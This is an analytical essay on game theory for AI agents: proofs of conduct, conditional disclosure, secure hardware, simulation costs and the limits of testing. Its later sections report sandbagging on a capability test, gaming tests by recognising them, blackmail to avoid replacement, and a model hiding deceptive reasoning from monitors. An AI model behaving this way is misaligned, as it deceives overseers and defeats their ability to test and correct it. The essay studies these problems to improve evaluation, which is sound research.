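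The outcome depends heavily on what a program does when it finds no proof. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell studied a program that sounds friendlier than FairBot because it cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by the same reasoning as before, such a proof exists. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved that when this program meets a FairBot with a limited search, it cooperates and the FairBot defects. Defecting by default therefore does no harm in this setting, provided both sides can prove cooperation. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) lists several designs that each cooperate with their own kind, but they do not necessarily all cooperate with one another.

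### Proving conduct without proving a motive

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn it 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues count this as a fault and correct it in a program called PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but it defects against programs that always cooperate. FairBot can prove that PrudentBot will cooperate with it in this game, but the proof does not show that PrudentBot is harmless, because PrudentBot behaves much like a greedy agent that cooperates only with those that can retaliate.

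Agents may still be able to avoid a fight by proving how they will act. Suppose that in the second round of the worked example, each agent submits a program that holds back if it can prove the other will hold back, and strikes otherwise. For two security-seekers, this works like the mutual ban on attacks described earlier, and they never fight.

Suppose a greedy agent would gain 5 by surprising its opponent but lose 10 in a war that both sides entered at the same moment. If it submits a program that strikes, the other program finds no proof of restraint and strikes too, and the greedy agent loses 10. If it submits a program that provably holds back, it loses nothing. So it will choose peace, and its opponent doesn't need to know that it is greedy. An agent that would profit even from open war still attacks, but the security-seeker then loses 10 instead of 20, because the attack doesn't catch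 it unprepared.

The motive still matters for everything the game leaves out. An operator can replace an agent's program the next day, and an agent that has provably renounced one kind of attack may still be able to attack in other ways. The motive behind a commitment matters less as the commitment covers more situations. Proving the motive itself could be much harder. Clifton asks how an agent could prove how much it values conflict relative to peace, even if its goals were written as a utility function. Trained networks generally contain no such statement of their goals.

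Formal proofs about real software are also laborious. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), language models read the opponent's code and infer what it does, without a formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language-model agents wrote the programs for such games, and their code analysed the opponent's program and adapted to it. This makes mutual code-reading more practical than it looked a few years ago, but the agents read written code, not the weights of a trained network. A language model can also misread code, so its reading provides evidence of how the opponent will behave but doesn't guarantee it.

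### Disclosure on condition

The players in these games know each other's payoffs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the theory to players with private information. In its main example, two countries dispute territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and if country 2 rejects it, they go to war. Country 1 does not know whether country 2 is strong or weak.

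In a numerical example, the territory is worth 1, war costs each side 0.1, and country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. A strong country 2 expects 0.6 from war and a weak one 0.2. Country 1 could offer 0.6, which either type would accept, and keep 0.4. Or it could offer 0.2, which would leave it with 0.8 if country 2 is weak but lead to a war worth only 0.2 to country 1 if country 2 is strong. If country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that country 2 is strong, the low offer gives it 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, which is more than 0.4. It therefore makes the low offer, and war follows whenever country 2 is strong.

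Country 2 keeps inspectors out even when it is strong, because inspectors who measured its strength would also find its weak point. The weak point could be in either of two places. Country 1 would lose more from attacking the wrong place than it would gain from attacking the right one, so it does not attack without knowing which is which. If country 2 let inspectors in, it would risk a sneak attack in return for an offer of 0.6, which is no more than it expects from war.

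DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional on the other side's commitments. Country 2 discloses only if country 1 has bound itself to leave the weak point alone and to give a strong country 2, say, 0.7. A strong country 2 then gets 0.7 and country 1 gets 0.3, compared with 0.6 and 0.2 if they had gone to war. A weak country 2 can still get the 0.2 it would have accepted anyway.

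The general result is a "folk theorem", a description of all the payoffs that equilibria can support. After learning its own type, each player submits a device that determines, based on the other devices, whether to disclose the player's type and how to act. An outcome can be an equilibrium if some joint plan of action achieves it and each player, knowing only its own type, expects at least as much as it could secure if the others set out to punish it.

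The devices that support such an outcome disclose all players' types and carry out the plan if every player has submitted the agreed device. If one player has submitted something else, the other players' devices share their types with each other but not with that player, and punish it. They must withhold their types from the deviator because better information could help it soften the punishment.

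The theorem requires disclosure to be verifiable, so that a player can stay silent but cannot pass itself off as another type. The devices must be able to respond to one another without circularity, and the players need a random signal that they can all see. The theorem also keeps Kydd's assumption that the players share a common prior. It does remove a condition in earlier work by Forges that no player could gain by misreporting its type. This matters because in some bargaining problems, no efficient agreement satisfies that condition.

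The theorem also applies when the private information is a motive rather than military strength. In that case, two security-seekers can disclose their motives to each other on condition that both hold back, and the spiral disappears. But the theorem shows only that such an equilibrium exists, and the agents may settle on a worse one.

Like Tennenholtz's program, the devices in the theorem recognise only the exact devices specified in advance. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct a program that responds to what other programs do. They start from a design by Caspar Oesterheld, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise does whatever the other program does against it. This chance of cooperating outright keeps two such programs from simulating each other for ever, but it can also let a player gain by deviating. In the version with private information, the gain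 is at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, which is about 2% of that payoff if ε is 1%, and 23% if ε is 10%. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that no current AI system or human institution has the transparency and powers of commitment that the framework requires.

### When agents see only part of each other

Agents often won't see a rival's full code and may know only which company built the rival or how it answered some test questions. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about the opponent's program instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted, and it depends on which one the opponent did submit. Full transparency means the belief puts all the probability on the right program, while no transparency means the belief is the same whatever the opponent submitted.

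A FairBot in this setting adds up the probabilities of the programs on the list that it can prove would cooperate. It cooperates if the total reaches a threshold, which Duclaux and colleagues call its caution. Other programs can now exploit it, because the real opponent may not be one of the programs it counted.

The researchers chose eight programs, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects and a FairBot with a limited search, and worked out what each would do against every other. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes. They varied it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, tried nine levels of caution, and listed the equilibria for each combination. They also simulated populations in which programs that score higher become more common.

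More transparency led to more cooperation, and the change was abrupt. With a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, while programs with a caution of 1 needed full transparency. In these cases, beliefs confused programs with similar behaviour. When they confused programs with similar code instead, the threshold at a caution of 0.5 was 0.07, but the pattern was the same. The exceptions were a few narrow ranges of low transparency, where populations cycled without settling. Some of the pairings also depend on the assumed answer to an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. If that answer is wrong, high transparency still brings full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

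In the security dilemma, caution corresponds to how sure a security-seeker must be that the other will hold back before it holds back itself. With the payoffs in the worked example, it must be at least 50% sure, which is a caution of 0.5. If being caught unprepared meant a loss of 50 instead of 20, it would have to be 80% sure. Peace should therefore require more transparency when the first-strike advantage is larger. The particular thresholds do not carry over, since they come from eight toy programs whose payoffs both players know. The Prisoner's Dilemma is also a harder case in one respect, because its players cannot sustain cooperation without some transparency, whereas two security-seekers who trusted each other would keep the peace anyway.

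A theorem by Duclaux and colleagues applies more widely than the simulations. If each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other side, partial transparency achieves nothing, and the pure equilibria (those without randomised choices) lead to the same outcomes as in the original game. Partial transparency therefore helps only if the part of an agent that others can see constrains what the agent will do. For example, a rival that can tell test questions from real encounters can pass every test and still attack.

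### Real code and decoys

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that it is difficult for an agent to demonstrate that the code it has shared governs its behaviour. The agent might supply a harmless decoy, or show its real code while a modified copy acts elsewhere. Reading the code directly from the machine that the agent runs on would expose a simple decoy but would not reveal copies on other machines.

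Secure hardware is currently the most practical way for an agent to prove which program it is running. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter the code and data inside. The hardware can issue an attestation, a proof that a particular program is running there unmodified. An agent that has inspected a program can then check that its rival is running it. This works only if the rival has to act through the sealed program, because an honest negotiator inside proves little if its owner also controls an attacker outside. It also requires trusting the hardware's maker, and attackers have broken into such processors before.

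Language-model agents may also use an attestation poorly. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models act for an inventor negotiating with an investor. They varied what the agent was told about its environment, and another model scored how much of the invention the agent disclosed, from 0 to 1.

| What the agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in a secure environment | 0.303 |
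| It is in a secure environment | 0.445 |
| It is in a secure environment, and a check confirms this | 0.468 |
| It is in a secure environment, but a check fails | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less when the check failed. When it succeeded, seven disclosed more than they had after an unsupported claim of security, and three disclosed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by about 71%. On average, the unsupported claim had a much larger effect than the proof that followed it.

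If agents treated evidence about motives in the same way, they would be worse at avoiding spirals than Kydd's players, who weigh good and bad news correctly. A failed check would reduce their trust, a successful one might not increase it, and a confident lie could persuade them almost as well as a proof. But the experiment was about trade secrets, its attestations were simulated, and the amount an agent discloses is only an indirect measure of what it believes. Several of the models were also already old when tested. Developers could probably train agents to weigh attestations correctly, so errors in weighing them are a weaker objection to hardware proofs than the problem of actions outside the sealed program.

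### When openness exposes a weakness

An agent that shares its code may also reveal its secrets to another agent that discloses nothing in return. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that designers could separate the code that governs an agent's strategy from the code that holds its private information, and expose only the strategy code. They add that agents could have copies of themselves inspect each other inside a "secure box", where the copies cannot affect the outside world. If a copy tries to pass on more than the agents' commitments allow, the box deletes its contents.

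*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models a similar arrangement for inventors. An inventor has to show an idea to sell it, but a buyer who has seen the idea no longer needs to pay. AI agents inside a trusted execution environment can instead inspect the invention, bargain over it and, if they reach no deal, have the hardware delete everything they learned. In the model, an inventor who could earn only 40% of the invention's value on their own gets 70% from the deal, and the buyer gets 30%.

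Stephenson and colleagues do not rely on any single piece of hardware being perfect. They divide the secret among several providers, so that k of them would have to collude to recover it. Suppose each provider's breach has a probability p of being detected, and the penalty for being caught is C. Collusion does not pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

kC × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p is 0.5, a secret held by one provider is safe up to a value of C, and one that takes three providers to recover is safe up to 21C. The owner of a more valuable secret can disclose only part of it.

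This reasoning applies better to inventions than to wars. Learning an agent's weak point could be worth more to its enemy than any penalty the provider would face for revealing it, and an enemy that won could protect the provider from having to pay. An agent might therefore allow this kind of inspection of its negotiating position, but not of the defences it would need if negotiations failed.

Zero-knowledge proofs keep the secret hidden because they establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Stephenson and colleagues object that the buyer has to know which statements to ask about. A buyer who learns that an object can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel may expect a forklift and receive an elephant. Likewise, a proof that an agent will not attack data centres does not show what it would do to the power lines that supply them.

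### When silence gives an agent away

If agents can easily and verifiably disclose their code, an agent with something to hide may not be able to conceal it by refusing inspection. The agents with the most benign intentions will disclose first. Those that stay silent then look worse on average, which gives the most benign of them a reason to disclose as well. This can continue until others infer that any agent still refusing has something to hide.

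*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the defender would be better off if nobody could disclose anything. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. The table shows each side's payoffs.

| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
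|---|---|---|
| Major attack | Defender 0, attacker −2 | Defender −10, attacker 3 |
| Minor attack | Defender 2, attacker 1 | Defender 2, attacker 2 |
| No attack | Defender 3, attacker 2 | Defender 3, attacker 0 |

An attacker who cannot tell the two types apart expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from holding back, so it chooses the minor attack and the defender gets 2. Now suppose an adviser on the defender's side knows the defender's type and can prove it publicly. If the defender is strong, the adviser will disclose this, because the attacker will then leave the defender alone. But the attacker can now infer from silence that the defender is weak, and it launches a major attack. The defender gets 3 half the time and −10 the other half, an average of −3.5. If the adviser could commit in advance to saying nothing, the defender would still get 2.

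Proofs of motive can have a similar effect. Suppose that in the worked example, some security-seekers can prove their motive without giving anything up, and no greedy agent can fake the proof. An agent without a proof then looks more likely to be greedy than before. The table shows the results if the thresholds for arming and striking stay the same.

| Security-seekers who can prove their motive | Probability that an agent without proof is greedy | Fights when two security-seekers without proof meet | Fights in all meetings between security-seekers |
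|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 9% | 9% |
| Half | 0.33 | 9% | 2.25% |
| Four in five | 0.56 | 51% | 2% |

In the last row, even a reassuring message lowers the probability that the other agent is greedy only from 0.56 to 0.35, so two security-seekers without proof both arm. Arming then gives no information about motive, and they fight whenever at least one of them has had a false alarm. Proofs of motive make fights much rarer overall, but the remaining fights are concentrated among agents that cannot supply one. An agent that cannot prove its motive fights 9% of the security-seekers it meets when no other agent can either, and about 10% when four in five agents can.

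The damage depends on why others think an agent is silent. If they can see that its hardware cannot issue proofs, and that this is unrelated to its motive, they learn nothing from its silence and the probability stays at 0.20. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite work showing that others need not treat silence as a confession when they are unsure whether a player can disclose. Conditional disclosure also helps, because an agent that stayed silent only to protect a weak point can prove its motive without exposing that weak point.

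### When only one side can be read

An agent built on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, may meet an agent whose workings are secret. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcome is then as bad as if neither could read the other. Duclaux and colleagues prove that in any pure equilibrium, a player who can change its behaviour undetected does whatever is best for it given the other's action. The closed agent therefore defects, and the open one has no reason to cooperate.

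The security dilemma is easier to resolve, because a security-seeker's best response to restraint is restraint. In the worked example, two security-seekers fight only if both have false alarms, and a closed agent that can read the open agent's motive no longer has false alarms. The open agent may still have one and arm itself. The closed agent can recognise this as fear, so it stays unarmed, and its restraint reassures the open agent. In this example, the spiral stops even though only one agent can read the other's motive.

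The danger comes from greedy closed agents. In the example, greedy agents always arm, partly because they do not know whether their opponent has identified them. If a greedy agent could read its opponent's suspicions, it could stay unarmed whenever the opponent was alarmed and wait for a better moment. Restraint would then no longer prove that an agent is a security-seeker, and the open agent would lose the evidence that had reassured it. An open agent is therefore safest if others can read its motive but not its present beliefs. Publishing an agent's weights partly achieves this, because the weights do not include the messages and instructions that the running agent has received. A rival could still guess at these and run the model on its guesses.

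A closed agent can narrow the gap by placing a copy of itself in a secure box, without its developer publishing anything. But the two developers would first have to agree on how their systems describe and check commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that without such coordination, it is not clear that independently trained networks could understand each other's commitments.

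## How accurately a trained model can be tested, and at what cost

A trained network contains no readable statement of its goals, so rivals have to test an agent built on one to learn its goals. They can run a copy in a sandbox (a sealed environment where its actions have no outside effects), send messages to the live agent, or examine its internal workings if they have access. The worked example allowed each agent a single message with an error rate of 0.3. How realistic that is depends on the resources a second test would require and how much it would reveal.

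### What a check costs, and who pays for it

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) examines the cost of testing an AI through the example of Alice, who has $100,000 in savings, and a company called Bobble, whose AI could manage them. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split equally. If Bobble has instructed it to defect, it takes both the savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. Alice can also decline the deal, in which case neither side gains anything, and she does so when she has no way to check the AI. Bobble then shares some of the AI's code, which lets Alice pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and learn what it will do.

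If Alice checked every time, Bobble would always cooperate and she would be wasting her $7,000, but if she stopped, Bobble would defect. They settle on a mix of choices that neither gains by changing. Trusting blindly saves Alice $7,000 but costs her $100,000 if Bobble defects, so she is indifferent between trusting and checking when it defects 7% of the time. Bobble earns $25,000 by cooperating and $150,000 by defecting unchecked, so it is indifferent when Alice trusts blindly one time in six and checks the other five. The table shows the results at other prices.

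| Price of a check | How often the AI defects | How often Alice checks | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 15% | 5 times in 6 | $6,250 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5 times in 6 | $16,250 |
| $1,000 | 1% | 5 times in 6 | $23,750 |

If the price of a check fell to $1,000 and Bobble still defected 7% of the time, Alice would check every time. Bobble expects this and defects less, until at 1% Alice is again indifferent between checking and not checking. Below $20,000, the price doesn't affect how often Alice checks, which depends only on how tempting defection is for Bobble. Above $20,000, a check is never worth the price, and Alice walks away. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, a cheap enough check always makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both players.

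Bobble decides whether its AI will defect, and the prospect of a check changes that decision. In the security dilemma, an agent's motive is already fixed when another agent probes it, so the resources a probe uses matter for a different reason. In the worked example, an agent is alarmed in 380 of 1,000 meetings and fights 72 frightened security-seekers. If it could learn the other agent's motive for certain before arming, it would stay unarmed in those 72 cases and the other agent would calm down. Avoiding those wars would save it 10 each, or 720 in total, so a perfect probe is worth 720/380, or about 1.9, per alarm.

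However, an alarmed opponent could probe too, and one probe is enough to prevent the fight, so each side would rather leave the cost to the other. If a probe costs 1, in equilibrium each alarmed agent probes 47% of the time, and fights between security-seekers fall from 9% of their meetings to 2.5%. If it costs 0.5, they probe 74% of the time and fights fall to 0.6%. Lowering the cost therefore increases probing here, unlike in Alice's case. Above a cost of 1.9, neither side probes, even though a probe would be worth up to 3.8 to the two of them together, because each ignores the other's benefit from avoiding the fight.

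The probe also has to come early. Once both agents have armed, one that learns its opponent is a security-seeker can infer that the opponent is frightened and about to strike. It still loses 10 rather than 20 by striking first, so the knowledge comes too late to help unless the agent can also reassure its opponent.

With these numbers, agents stop probing when a perfect probe costs about a fifth of what a war would cost them. Running a copy of a program many times probably costs far less than that if the conflict is at all serious, so the model's assumption that probing is costly relative to war looks weak wherever an agent can get a faithful copy of its rival.

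Bad outcomes can persist even when checks take few resources. If two agents are each certain that the other will attack, neither can learn anything from a simulation, so neither will run one that takes any resources at all. Kovařík and colleagues find that only a subsidy for simulation eliminates the bad equilibrium in the Stag Hunt. With the subsidy, the simulator always runs the simulation. The simulated hunter knows this and hunts the stag, and the simulator does the same. A third party could offer such a subsidy, but the simulator may take the money and inspect carelessly.

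### When a check leaves both sides worse off

Simulation can help only the simulator in a game where one side's gain is always the other's loss, but it can hurt both sides in games where they would otherwise cooperate. Kovařík and colleagues describe two partners who could start a business that earns each of them 100. The second partner protects the money with a four-letter password. The first could try to guess it, gaining 200 if right and going to prison if wrong. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so the first partner doesn't try. But if the first could easily simulate the second and learn the password, the first would steal the money. The second expects this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

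The secure boxes and separated code described earlier are meant to prevent this, by letting through the motive and holding back the password.

Being able to simulate another player can also leave the simulator worse off. In another of their games, the simulator gets a payoff of 2 if it cannot simulate, but may get only 1 if it can simulate for free. The other player knows that the simulator will see its choice and respond to it, so it commits to a stubborn move it would otherwise have no reason to make. In a dispute between AI agents, the one that is easy to simulate could make a threat credible in the same way.

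Alice's programmer learns exactly what the AI will do. Many AI systems choose partly at random, and a tester who cannot predict the random draws learns only the probability of each choice. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, find that this can eliminate the benefit of simulation. In their version, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot will either return it with $20,000 of profit or keep it. A simulation costs $2,000 and reveals the probability that the robot will return the money.

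Bob gains by making the robot slightly dishonest. If it cooperates 99% of the time, Alice will still lend after seeing the simulation's result. At 85%, her expected profit from lending is $2,000, just enough to pay for the simulation. But she has already paid for it by the time she decides, so she will lend as long as she expects any profit. Bob can therefore lower the rate to just over 83%, where her expected profit is almost nothing. Alice foresees that her profit won't cover the price of a simulation, so she doesn't buy one. Without it she has no reason to trust the robot, so she doesn't lend, as before.

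A greedy agent could exploit a security-seeker in the same way. With the losses in the worked example, a security-seeker holds back as long as the chance of an attack is below one half. If a greedy agent attacked 49% of the time, it could let the security-seeker measure this figure exactly, and the security-seeker would still hold back. The security-seeker's expected loss would be 9.8, compared with 10 if it struck, so the accurate measurement would barely benefit it.

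The tester could prevent this by committing in advance to reject any agent that ever attacks, as FairBot does by requiring a proof. Both papers on simulation assume instead that the simulator does whatever is best for it after seeing the result. Another remedy in the 2024 paper is a cautious middle option. Without the robot knowing, Alice might make a loan that earns each side only $10,000 but limits her loss to $25,000. Bob then has to keep the robot at about 88% or better, because below that Alice would choose the cautious loan, which is worth less to him. At 88%, her expected profit from a full loan is about $5,900, which more than covers the cost of the simulation. For agents that might fight, the equivalent would be limited cooperation that leaves them less exposed, which models with only two actions don't include.

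In the password game, a simulation that reveals only the odds would show that the second partner picks a password at random, but not which one, so the business could go ahead. Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation with unpredictable randomness can be better for both sides when cooperation depends on privacy.

### Whether a probe can look like an attack

Alice's AI never reacts to being simulated, because it either doesn't find out or cannot do anything about it. This assumption is fair for a copy in a sandbox. An agent without a copy has to test the live system, and scanning it for weaknesses produces much the same traffic whether the aim is to assess it or to break in.

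In the worked example, suppose an alarmed security-seeker meets another security-seeker. If it doesn't probe, there is a 30% chance that the other is also alarmed and they fight. Suppose instead that it probes the live system, and that every opponent that mistakes the probe for an attack responds with a real one. If more than 30% of security-seekers make that mistake, the probe causes more fights than it prevents, even if it is perfectly accurate and uses no resources.

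The economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, analyse a more general version, in which one player moves first and the other sees a peaceful move as hostile with probability π. If the second player answers apparent hostility in kind, the first should act peacefully only when its probability that the other is greedy is below

1 − l / ((1 − π)(1 + l)).

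Here l is the extra harm from being surprised rather than fighting openly, divided by the benefit of peace over open war. Both are 10 in the worked example, so l is 1. The first player then tolerates up to a 50% chance that the other is greedy if the other never misreads it (π = 0), 44% if π is 0.1, and 29% if π is 0.3. If π is 0.5, it gains nothing from acting peacefully, even towards an opponent that is certainly not greedy. Acemoglu and Wolitzky speculate that misperceptions are more common where military actions are hard to observe, such as in cyber operations. If so, they may also be more common between agents whose probes would be cyber operations.

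A provocative test may also produce the hostility it is looking for. According to the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, when the model believed that another model was about to replace it, it resorted to blackmail in 84% of cases, threatening to reveal an extramarital affair. This was troubling behaviour, but it doesn't settle what kind of agent the model was. A greedy agent might blackmail people whenever it paid, while a security-seeking one might do so only under threat. A tester who threatens the agent in every trial cannot tell the two apart, so the tests also need trials in which the agent is safe and has something to gain. (Whether a model has one stable motive across such situations is a further problem.)

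### What a test shows about an agent that expects to be tested

A greedy agent has a reason to look peaceful during a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) examines how much this matters. In its example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if none reveals a security hole, uses it for 10,000 real tasks. The company thinks there is an even chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it wants to plant security holes in the code.

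A misaligned assistant that understands the situation can choose how often to plant holes. If it instead planted them in a fixed 1% of all tasks, it would have almost no chance of passing 1,000 tests, and a pass would reduce the odds that it is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. The table shows what an assistant that can choose its rate should do if it cares only about planting holes in real tasks. Kovařík and colleagues describe the two cases of partial recognition in general terms, and the figures for them here illustrate the same model.

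| What the misaligned assistant can recognise | When it plants holes | Chance of passing | Holes in 10,000 real tasks if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tests nor real tasks | In about 1 task in 1,000, at random | 37% | 10 |
| 5% of real tasks, no tests | Only in tasks it knows are real | 100% | 500 |
| 99.9% of tests, no real tasks | In every task it does not know is a test | 37% | 10,000 |
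| All tests and all real tasks | In every real task | 100% | 10,000 |

The first row shows the company's best case, in which tests look exactly like real work. Even then, a pass only lowers the probability that the assistant is misaligned from 50% to 27%. The tests also restrain a misaligned assistant, since planting holes more often would be too risky.

The second row is more worrying because the tests have no flaw that reveals they are tests. The assistant behaves perfectly unless it sees something that could only occur in real use, such as a code base too large for any tester to have invented. On these assumptions, waiting for such a sign is worthwhile for the assistant if more than about one real task in 1,000 contains one. Extra tests then achieve nothing, because the assistant will pass them all. In the third row, a few more realistic tests would probably catch it.

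Kovařík and colleagues write about missed threats, whereas rational spirals come from false alarms, but the two are connected. Suppose a tester believes its test has an error rate of 0.1 in both directions. As in the worked example, 200 of 1,000 agents are greedy and 800 are security-seeking. The greedy agents recognise the test and fail it only 1% of the time, while the security-seekers fail 10% of the time through honest mistakes. The tester sees 82 failures and gives each of those agents a 69% probability of being greedy, but only 2 of them are. If it attacks all 82, it hits 40 security-seekers for every greedy agent. A tester that understood the problem would treat a failure as mildly reassuring, but it would need to know how often greedy agents see through the test, which they have good reason to conceal.

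### Behaviour, written reasoning and internal workings

Agents can defeat tests without a human-like understanding of them. Kovařík and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers evolved digital organisms, measured how quickly they reproduced in particular test episodes, and tried to weed out the fast ones. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly in those episodes and quickly in all others. In another case, human evaluators rewarded a simulated robotic hand for grasping an object, and the hand learned to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

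Language models can recognise tests more explicitly, and this evaluation awareness can grow quickly during training. In one experimental training run that Apollo Research and OpenAI described in September 2025, it rose from 2% to 20.6%. Such a figure is hard to convert into an error rate for tests of motives, because a model may recognise a test and still behave as it would have anyway. But it counts against the assumption that testers can keep tests indistinguishable from reality.

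Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can learn things from it that behaviour alone doesn't show. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a case in which Claude 3.7 took a biology test after reading that a high score would prevent its release. In its reasoning, it first planned to give some wrong answers to stay below the 50% threshold. It then decided that the situation looked like a test of ethical behaviour, and submitted correct answers. A tester who saw only the answers would have concluded that the model was simply being honest. The reasoning shows that the suspicion of a test played a part, but not what the model would have done without that suspicion.

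Evidence from a model's reasoning is reliable only as long as the model has no incentive to hide that reasoning. When OpenAI penalised one of its reasoning models for showing deceptive thoughts, the model eventually learned to leave out the signs of deception but continued to misbehave. An agent that expects rivals to read its reasoning is under similar pressure if its developer trains it on the outcomes of its encounters with them.

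Examining a network's internal activations might get around this, since a model has less control over them than over what it writes. Kovařík and colleagues think these methods may be harder to deceive than ordinary tests. But they warn that training a model against a detector of deceptive thoughts could teach it to evade the detector, and they note that Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, doubts that such methods can detect deception reliably. None of this provides an error rate for Kydd's model. The evidence does suggest that errors are more common for agents with something to hide than for others, whereas Kydd uses the same rate for both.

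The accuracy of a test depends at least as much on the tester's access to the model as on the method. A developer can wipe a model's memory between tests, read its unedited reasoning, look at its activations, and limit its inputs in use to ones that resemble the tests. A rival agent often sees only the messages that the other agent chooses to send. If the other agent runs on a model that anyone can rent, the rival can test that model, but without the operator's private instructions and records. The agent being tested may also remember earlier probes and notice when a conversation resembles one.

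Developers, however, have the strongest interest in the result. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. HP's printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing and began to reject them months later, after an update. A developer that says its agent is peaceful may have the best evidence available, but a rival has little reason to believe the claim. An outside inspector with the developer's level of access could provide better assurance, if both sides trusted the inspector and the developer could not change the agent afterwards.

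### Why better tests need not mean fewer fights

Whether each improvement in the test leads to fewer fights between security-seekers depends on what an agent does after an alarm. The table compares two rules, using the worked example's prior of 0.2 and its fixed thresholds. Under the first, an agent strikes as soon as its belief that the other is greedy passes 0.5, even if its only evidence is an alarming message. Under the second, it must first see whether the other arms. The last two columns give an agent's total losses from war in 1,000 meetings, including meetings with greedy agents.

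| Error rate | Belief in greed after an alarm | Fights between security-seekers, may strike at once | Fights between security-seekers, must wait | Losses, may strike at once | Losses, must wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 9% | 9% | 3,320 | 3,320 |
| 0.19 | 0.52 | 34% | 4% | 6,360 | 2,670 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 19% | 1% | 4,440 | 2,280 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 2% | 0.01% | 2,260 | 2,020 |

At an error rate of 0.3, an alarm is too weak to justify a strike under either rule, so a fight still requires a false alarm on each side. The chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. When the error rate falls below 0.2, a single alarm becomes convincing enough to act on. An agent that is free to strike no longer waits for the other's behaviour to confirm or correct its belief, so one false alarm on either side starts a fight. At an error rate of 0.1, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9,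 or 19%. The error rate has to fall below about 0.046 before fights are less common than they were at 0.3.

An agent that must wait keeps its second source of evidence, and the frequency of its fights falls in proportion to the square of the error rate. Striking early makes sense only if waiting is dangerous. It may be, because the other side may attack before anyone can see it arming, as in the variant of *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* with first-round attacks. AI agents could easily be in this position, because an undisclosed flaw in a rival's software is a weapon that the rival cannot see. Making preparations visible, or attacks slower, might then prevent more fights than a better test would.

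Even with the waiting rule, the improvement isn't steady over the whole range. At an error rate of 0.5, the messages are pure noise, so every security-seeker keeps its prior of 0.2 and none of them arm. They never fight each other, but each loses 4,000 in 1,000 meetings to surprise attacks by greedy agents. Security-seekers start fighting each other when the error rate drops below about 0.37 and alarms first become worth acting on. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note a similar effect in their model, where hostility can be most likely at a middling rate of misperception, and they credit Fearon with the point that moderately accurate signals are the worst.

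The effect also occurs outside spirals. *Arms Races and War*, Balsgaard's doctoral thesis (2016), finds it in a bargaining model in the third chapter, written with Thomas Jensen. State A demands a share of some territory, and state B accepts or fights. A doesn't know what war would cost B. Suppose, for illustration, that each side has an even chance of winning, and that war would cost A 10% of the territory's value and B 12%, 20% or 30% with equal probability. With no further information, A does best to demand 62%, which B accepts whatever its costs, so there is never a war.

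Now A acquires a signal that identifies B's costs correctly 80% of the time. It demands 62%, 70% or 80%, depending on the signal. In 10% of cases, the signal overstates B's costs, so A demands too much and B fights. A is still acting rationally, and its average return rises from 62% to 67%. Balsgaard and Jensen explain that a state with better information is wrong less often but more confident when it is wrong. The example also shows that a rival may want to improve its tests even if this makes war more likely.

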